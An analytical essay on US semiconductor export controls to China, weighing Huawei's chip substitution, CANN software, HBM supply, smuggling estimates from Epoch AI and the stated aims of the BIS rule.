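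Beijing's curbs on H200 imports are a partial test of whether relaxing export controls would restore China's dependence on American chips. At the H100's rated speed, the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong represent about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. A government willing to forgo that much is committed to substitution whether or not Washington sells, so relaxing the controls would not restore the old dependence. Critics can reply that the controls taught Beijing not to rely on American chips. Both may be true, in which case the controls sped up substitution, but removing them now would not slow it.

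Forced substitution may help Huawei most in software. CANN, its software for programming Ascend chips, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI says that could change as chip shortages push Chinese laboratories onto Ascend, they run into its faults, and Huawei uses what they learn to improve both CANN and the next chip. Huawei has published much of CANN's code and added hardware to the Ascend 950 that makes it easier to program for people used to Nvidia's chips.

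The potential gains are large. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens a second per processor, depending only on the software that ran the model. Few of the yield techniques offer as much, but Epoch AI considers the process barely under way.

American companies also worry about their own future. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) told BIS that overseas markets make up more than 80 per cent of American chip sales, and that this revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. In a later comment, SIA (2025) complained that other governments were negotiating better access to foreign markets while the United States had negotiated none. The 80 per cent figure covers all foreign sales, not only those to China.

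The argument is also weak for Nvidia at the moment. Epoch AI reports that the company is reducing the memory on its next flagship because HBM is scarce and expensive. While parts are short, Nvidia can sell elsewhere most of what it doesn't sell to China. Toolmakers would find it harder to replace Chinese sales. China accounts for a fifth of ASML's expected sales and recently made up almost half of Besi's, so the controls that most limit Chinese manufacturing also cost sellers the most.

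Critics also argue that the controls will lose force as Chinese capacity grows. Epoch AI's model supports this for memory, where Nvidia's lead shrinks quickly. Supporters reply that the weakness of Huawei's chips then becomes the main limit. In the same model, which counts only Chinese HBM, the gap in total computing power falls from roughly 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028. If the gap kept halving every two years, it would take another 13 years to close, though it would probably narrow faster in Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory.

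Evasion is the most awkward evidence for supporters of export controls. They can fairly argue that Huawei's supply of TSMC dies and foreign HBM reflects late rules and weak enforcement, since most of the stockpiled HBM was legal when China bought it. Huawei's output would have been far smaller without those parts, which suggests that controls work when they block supply.

Future smuggling might not narrow Huawei's gap with Nvidia much either. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

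The two sides also differ over what the controls are for. In the November rule, BIS justifies them by the danger that Chinese companies could train advanced models for cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation. One sufficiently good model is enough for some of those purposes, and Huawei can probably supply the chips to train it, however many wafers it wastes. If the controls are meant to limit how many people, companies and military units China can equip with AI, the total supply of chips matters, and China has a severe shortage.
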